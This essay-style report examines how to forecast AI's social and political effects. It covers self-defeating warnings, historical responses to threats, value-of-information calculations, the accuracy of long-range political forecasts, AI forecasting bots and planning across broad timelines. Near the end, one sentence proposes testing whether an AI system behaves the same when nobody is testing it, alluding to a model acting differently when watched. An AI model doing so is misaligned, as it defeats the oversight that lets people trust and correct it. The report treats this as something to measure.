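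The proof does not cover sudden decisions. Suppose governments would ban dangerous AI if the forecast reached 30%, cutting the risk from 40% to 5%, and would otherwise do nothing. Any forecast below 30% would then be too low, and any forecast of 30% or more would be too high, so no forecast would be correct. An accurate forecast is possible, though not a confident one, if the forecaster doesn't know what threshold would trigger a ban. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20% and 40%, a forecast of about 27% gives a 36% chance of a ban, making the overall risk about 27% too.

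Grunberg and Modigliani showed only that a correct forecast can exist. Finding it requires knowing how people will react, which is what AI forecasters know least about. There may also be several correct forecasts. If investors fund AI heavily when they expect human-level systems soon and lose interest when they do not, then either "soon" or "not soon" could come true once enough people believe it. In that case, a forecaster could not determine which one to publish from evidence about the technology alone.

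The AI Futures Project intends its November forecast as a warning. If readers act on it and AI companies slow down, the predicted event won't happen in 2027, and some people will conclude that the forecasters exaggerated. The forecast will be easier to check if readers ignore it, but then the warning will have failed. Forecasters can reduce this confusion by publishing two numbers, one for what will happen if nobody changes course and one for what they expect.

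### Do people sleepwalk into disasters?

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argues that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Schubert's examples include Karl Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert revolution, and predictions that the world would run out of resources. Schubert calls this tendency sleepwalk bias and suggests it should make us more sceptical of predictions of existential catastrophe.

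History contains cases on both sides:

| Threat | Warning | Reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the ozone layer | Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases would destroy it | A treaty in 1987 to phase the gases out | The ozone layer is slowly recovering |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975 | A treaty in 1968, alliances and diplomatic pressure | About seven countries in 1975 and nine today |
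| Year 2000 computer bug | Programmers warned throughout the 1990s | Repairs costing hundreds of billions of dollars | Few serious failures |
| Climate change | Scientists warned governments by the late 1980s | Treaties from 1992 and support for clean energy | Fossil-fuel emissions more than 60% above their 1990 level |
| COVID-19 | The World Health Organization declared an emergency on 30 January 2020 | Most Western governments waited until March | Millions of deaths, with vaccines within a year |

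The first two fit Schubert's argument well. Kennedy himself said that the weapons would spread unless governments succeeded in stopping them. The computer bug is weaker evidence than it seems, because countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. The threat may have been smaller than people feared.

Climate change and COVID-19 show that a well-publicised threat doesn't guarantee a timely response. People did respond to both. Cheap renewable energy has made the worst emissions paths less likely, and COVID-19 vaccines arrived faster than almost anyone had predicted. But the responses were too late or too weak to prevent most of the harm. Forecasters who ask only whether people will react may therefore predict the reaction correctly and still misjudge the outcome.

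These five cases aren't a fair sample, and nobody has assembled one. People remember dramatic warnings, and quietly prevented disasters leave few traces. But the cases suggest what makes a strong reaction more likely. A handful of companies made most of the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and they could develop substitutes, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels, and replacing them meant rebuilding much of the economy. The ozone treaty also came two years after scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, which made the danger much easier to picture than the chemists' 1974 theory had.

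AI resembles the ozone case in that only a few companies can train the most advanced models and only a few can make the chips. In other ways it looks more like climate change. There is no obvious substitute for more capable AI, large amounts of money depend on it, and each country worries that a rival will gain if it slows down alone. There may also be no clear warning of the dangers that concern people most, or the warning may come too late to help.

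The record of AI forecasts doesn't settle whether forecasters have sleepwalk bias either. Respondents to AI Digest's survey expected the American public to become much more worried about AI in 2025 than it did, which is the reverse of the bias. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement about AI risk, concerned participants became less worried after seeing policy responses they had left out of their earlier reasoning. These errors could both occur if the public reacts slowly at first and then quickly.

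The main reason to doubt that Schubert's argument carries over to AI is that AI may advance faster than governments can respond. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first warning, and the first treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons came more than 20 years after the first bomb. If AGI arrives around 2050, as the median LEAP expert expects, governments have a similar amount of time. If AI replaces human AI researchers in 2027, governments would have to react about ten times as fast as they did to ozone depletion.

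## Where should forecasting effort go?

More forecasting helps most where a better forecast would change what somebody does, which isn't necessarily where the uncertainty is largest. Some large uncertainties won't shrink with more study, and reducing others wouldn't change any decision. Forecasters now put most of their effort into what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, and much less into laws and public opinion. The evidence favours moving some effort to these last two subjects, mainly by collecting regular data and asking what particular events would lead to. It gives little reason to expect reliable predictions of AI politics ten years ahead, so part of the effort should go into preparations that don't depend on such predictions.

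### What a forecast is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the person making it knew a given fact beforehand. If L(a) is the cost that follows from taking action *a*, the value of knowing a fact X is

**V(X) = minₐ E[L(a)] − E[minₐ E[L(a) | X]]**

The first term is the expected cost of the best action chosen without knowing X. The second is the expected cost when the person learns X before choosing. The value is never negative, because the person can ignore what they learn, and it is zero if the same action is best whatever X is.

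Suppose a government will lose 100 if AI can do something harmful and society takes it up, and nothing otherwise. The probability of capability is 0.9, the probability of uptake is 0.5, and the two are independent. Preparing costs 30 and prevents the loss entirely. The expected loss from doing nothing is 45, so the government should prepare.

If it could learn in advance whether AI will be capable, it would avoid spending 30 on preparation in the one case in ten where the answer is no. Its expected cost would fall to 27, so knowing this is worth 3. If it could instead learn whether society will adopt the technology, it would need to prepare only half the time, at an expected cost of 15, so knowing that is worth 15. Learning both would cut the expected cost to 13.5.

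In this case the two unknowns rank in the same order by value of information as by variance share (9% and 82%). If both probabilities are 0.5, the best choice without more information is to do nothing, at an expected cost of 25. Learning either fact lowers the expected cost to 15, so each is worth 10.

If preparing instead costs 60, and both probabilities are still 0.5, a government that learned that AI will be capable would still do nothing, because its expected loss of 50 would be less than the cost of preparing. It would also do nothing if it learned only that AI will be widely adopted. Answering either the technical or the social question alone is therefore worth nothing, but answering both is worth 10, because the government would then prepare only when the loss was otherwise certain.

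Real forecasts seldom settle even one question. In the original example, with preparation at 30, suppose a study of uptake is equally likely to raise the probability from 50% or to lower it by the same amount:

| Uptake probability after the study | Share of the variance in uptake removed | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or 40% | 4% | 0 |
| 70% or 30% | 16% | 1.5 |
| 80% or 20% | 36% | 6 |
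| 90% or 10% | 64% | 10.5 |
| 100% or 0% | 100% | 15 |

The government should prepare whenever the probability of uptake is above one third, so a study that leaves the probability at 40% or 60% would not change its decision. If researchers could settle the question of capability but could move the probability of uptake only to 40% or 60%, the work on capability would be worth more, even though uptake accounts for nine times as much of the variance.

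A forecast also has to arrive early enough to act on. If preparing takes 18 months, one that becomes accurate only a year ahead comes too late. The value of a forecast depends on who is using it. A labour ministry setting its retraining budget mainly needs to know how fast firms will adopt AI. A regulator deciding which models to test needs to know what the models can do, even if few firms have bought them.

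### What forecasters ask about now

Nobody appears to keep a full count of AI forecasting questions by subject, but three collections give a rough idea:

| Collection | Technology | Society | Both or other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular questions on two platforms, classified by McCaslin and colleagues | 48% on the acceleration of AI | 33% social, political and economic | 7% on harms |
| AI Digest's survey for 2025 | 5 benchmarks | 1 on public concern | 1 on revenue, 4 on OpenAI's risk ratings |
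| Main themes of LEAP's first ten surveys | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The best-known surveys of AI researchers lean further towards technology, since they leave adoption out.

Of LEAP's ten themes, three mainly concern the technology (general progress, robotics and the arrival of AGI) and three mainly concern society (adoption, the economy, and security and geopolitics). The other four are AI in science, AI research and the companies that do it, risks, and benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth survey, which covered benefits and how much people value AI.

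The social questions in these surveys are mostly about use and money. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's 2025 summary of the first three surveys, gives results for about a dozen questions. Three are about what AI can do, one is about its overall impact, and the other eight are about use, investment or jobs. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars' share of American taxi-app rides to rise from 0.27% in late 2024 to 20% by the end of 2030. None of the questions is about a law or public opinion.

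Spending is harder to divide between technical and social questions, because some grants paid for both. Open Philanthropy funded Metaculus's 2019 tournament and the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, and each included both kinds. AI companies also unintentionally help technical forecasters by testing each new model and publishing the scores, whereas forecasters who want to know how voters feel about AI have to wait for a pollster to ask.

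### How far ahead can anyone forecast politics?

The main evidence comes from a study the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005, in which he asked political experts about events one to five years ahead. They struggled to do better than simple extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, and their accuracy fell the further ahead they forecast. The study didn't show that experts do no better than chance, though readers often took it that way, and it had no data on forecasts beyond five years.

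*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined old forecasts that could not be fully checked until 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that borders would change or regions would secede.

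The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The last column of the table shows what a forecaster would have scored by always giving the average frequency of such events, a figure nobody could have known at the time.

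| Subject | Specialists | Others | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead can contain information. Specialists did clearly better than others on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated how often borders would change.

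The evidence is thin, though. Only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' advantage rests on very few events, and the 1988 group had only four specialists. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. A law on AI is more like the policy changes on which Tetlock's experts struggled to beat simple extrapolation. Long-range forecasting might work better for some slower influences on AI policy, such as which countries can make advanced chips.

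Experts in LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, were very uncertain about the timing of regulation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

These answers are close to what a forecaster would give who assumed the same risk every year. If an event has a probability *f* each year and the years are independent, its chance of happening within *T* years is

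**1 − (1 − f)ᵀ**

If *f* is about 14%, the chance, counting from mid-2026, would be 32% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030 and 73% by the end of 2034. The combined forecast contains little more than a guess at how often such things happen, even if the experts had detailed reasons for their dates. A company couldn't use the forecast to decide which year to prepare for.

Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A government can restrict AI in dozens of ways, and a question that lists only some of them can leave out the one that matters. Questions about benchmarks rarely have this problem.

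Long-range forecasts often can't be scored. Open Philanthropy's review *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many old forecasts were too imprecise to judge. Open Philanthropy also notes that even precise forecasts can become impossible to check if the agency that measured a quantity stops measuring it reliably.

Discussion among well-informed people doesn't reliably reduce the uncertainty. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group changed the other's views much.

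### What AI forecasters have changed

AI systems can now answer short-term social and political questions about as well as the best people. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that is roughly the difference between assigning the actual outcome a probability of 49% and assigning it 60%. The gap was 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 by summer, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so combining more bots didn't help.

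Individual bots have done even better in open competition. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He reversed that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), when AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer contest. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but AI systems also did well in the final results, taking the top two places in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

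A separate test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, and that one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment.

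The market questions are also easier than they look, because entrants can see the market price. *The Copier Line*, a critique from August 2026, calculates that 442 of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying it, and that none demonstrably beat it. Superforecasters didn't demonstrably beat the price either, so this doesn't count against AI in particular.

The more serious limit is the time horizon. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in the result, but the objection is right, because questions that close within a season can't show whether a bot, or anyone else, can forecast the politics of 2035.

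Even so, competent short-term forecasts that are easy to produce change where human effort is useful. If a bot can estimate every week whether a bill will leave its committee, people can spend more time choosing the questions, defining them so that they can be scored, and collecting the data that settle them. An early example is *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. It presents forecasts from three AI companies next to those of political scientists and Metaculus users, and includes a version of the political scientists' forecasts that corrects for their tendency to be too pessimistic.

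### Forecasts that depend on a law or an accident

Officials mostly want to know what will happen if they act and if they don't. Forecasts conditional on a policy address this directly, and *About FRI* lists them as part of the Forecasting Research Institute's work. McCaslin and colleagues use the same method in their conditional trees to find the events that would most change an estimate of risk.

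Most conditional forecasts can't be scored because their conditions never come true. They can also mislead, because governments tend to act when things look bad. Suppose the next generation of AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 20% chance of a serious accident, or mild, with a 2% chance. A licensing law would halve the risk in either case. Legislators have an 80% chance of passing it if AI is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is mild. An accurate forecaster will then give a 9.0% chance of an accident if the law passes and 5.3% if it doesn't, so the law seems to make accidents more likely. Both forecasts are correct, but they combine the law's effect with what its passage reveals about AI, so an official who read them as advice would reject a good law.

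Forecasters can avoid much of this by asking about the law separately for dangerous and mild AI. Each pair of answers would then show the risk falling by half. But forecasters would need a way to tell which kind of AI has arrived, and they would have even fewer forecasts that anyone can check.

Accidents are probably better conditions for forecasts than laws. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Together these imply a chance of about 31% by 2035, far higher than the 5% that concerned forecasters in the adversarial collaboration gave to an international pause. It would be useful to ask forecasters what the American government, the EU and the leading AI companies will do in the year after such an event. The panel disagrees about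 this, with some members expecting a warning event to lead to protective rules before anything worse happens.

### Monthly figures on use and opinion

Some of the worst social forecasts started from bad data, such as the old revenue figure and the single poll of 1,000 people in AI Digest's survey. Combining twelve monthly polls of that size would cut the sampling error by more than two-thirds.

Collecting data monthly instead of yearly adds little to long-range forecasts if the quantity follows a steady trend with random shocks, as costs do in Farmer and Lafond's model. The best estimate of the trend then depends only on the first and last values and the time between them, so sixty monthly figures over five years improve on six yearly ones only by reducing measurement error. Forecasters of the 2030s therefore need a series that starts now and keeps its definitions unchanged more than they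 need frequent figures.

Frequently updated figures help forecasters notice a change of direction. A yearly survey could miss a sudden fall in trust after an accident for months, and legislators might act before the next one. A government could also decide in advance how to respond when an indicator reaches a given level, for instance by expanding retraining if daily use of AI at work doubles within a year. Without such a rule, a new indicator may only give people more to argue about. Opinion figures in particular are a weak guide to law, since most American adults already think AI is developing too fast, yet Congress has passed none of the main bills to limit it.

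### Better measures of what AI can do

Social forecasts depend on technical ones. LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The experts expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025.

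Even if we knew how fast AI will progress, much of the uncertainty about losses from crime would remain. If progress is rapid, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses will reach $93 billion or more. That is $23 billion above their middle forecast for rapid progress, almost as large as the $24 billion difference between the slow and rapid cases.

Technical measurement already gets the most attention, and economists expect the speed of progress until 2030 to explain only about 5% of the variance in growth. These are good reasons not to build another mathematics benchmark, but weaker reasons not to measure what firms and regulators need to know, such as whether a system is reliable over weeks of ordinary work or behaves the same when nobody is testing it. For example, an independent test of the sepsis tool before its sale would have helped hospitals more than a forecast of how many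 of them would buy it.

Survey designers could also improve their questions with little effort. Adding a second set of scenarios for 2040 to the economists' survey would make it possible to separate disagreement about later technology from disagreement about its effects. But it would lengthen an already long survey, and few people have firm views on how good robots will be in 2040.

### Plans for a wide range of dates

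Some decisions don't need a sharper forecast. *Broad Timelines*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that because experts persistently disagree, most people should be very unsure when AI will transform the world. Its median date is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years ahead. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects advanced AI early, gave an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 for AI as good as top experts at nearly all mental work.

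Forethought warns officials against two mistakes. One is picking whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. The other is waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until only crude measures are possible. Forethought recommends spreading effort over early and late dates, with some extra weight on early ones because the world would be least prepared for them.

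The possibility that transformative AI arrives late also matters for planning. If it arrives in 2028, the same president and mostly the same companies will probably be in charge. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, a war over Taiwan or double-digit unemployment, so plans that depend on today's politicians and firms would lose much of their value. Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Forethought estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner, so writing one keeps about 80% of its expected value.

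That figure is itself a forecast. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Someone who accepts that estimate and thinks the book would be useless afterwards should expect it to keep at most 35–65% of its value. Planning broadly makes precise dates less necessary, but it still requires rough probabilities.

Preparing without a forecast works best when preparation costs little. In the government example, perfect knowledge of both capability and uptake would cut the expected cost from 30 to 13.5. If engineers or officials found a way to prepare for 10 instead of 30, the government could do better still by preparing every time, with no forecast at all. A lower cost also makes disagreement matter less. Ana puts the chance of the loss at 45% and Ben puts it at 25%, so if preparing costs 30, Ana would prepare and Ben would not, but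 if it costs 10, both would. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are probably measures of this kind, since people who see AI as a normal technology and the AI Futures Project both support them.

Other decisions can't be hedged so easily. A government can't both halt large training runs and let them continue, and a job guarantee for millions of people is too expensive to set up just in case. Officials who face such choices will still need to know what would happen under each option.
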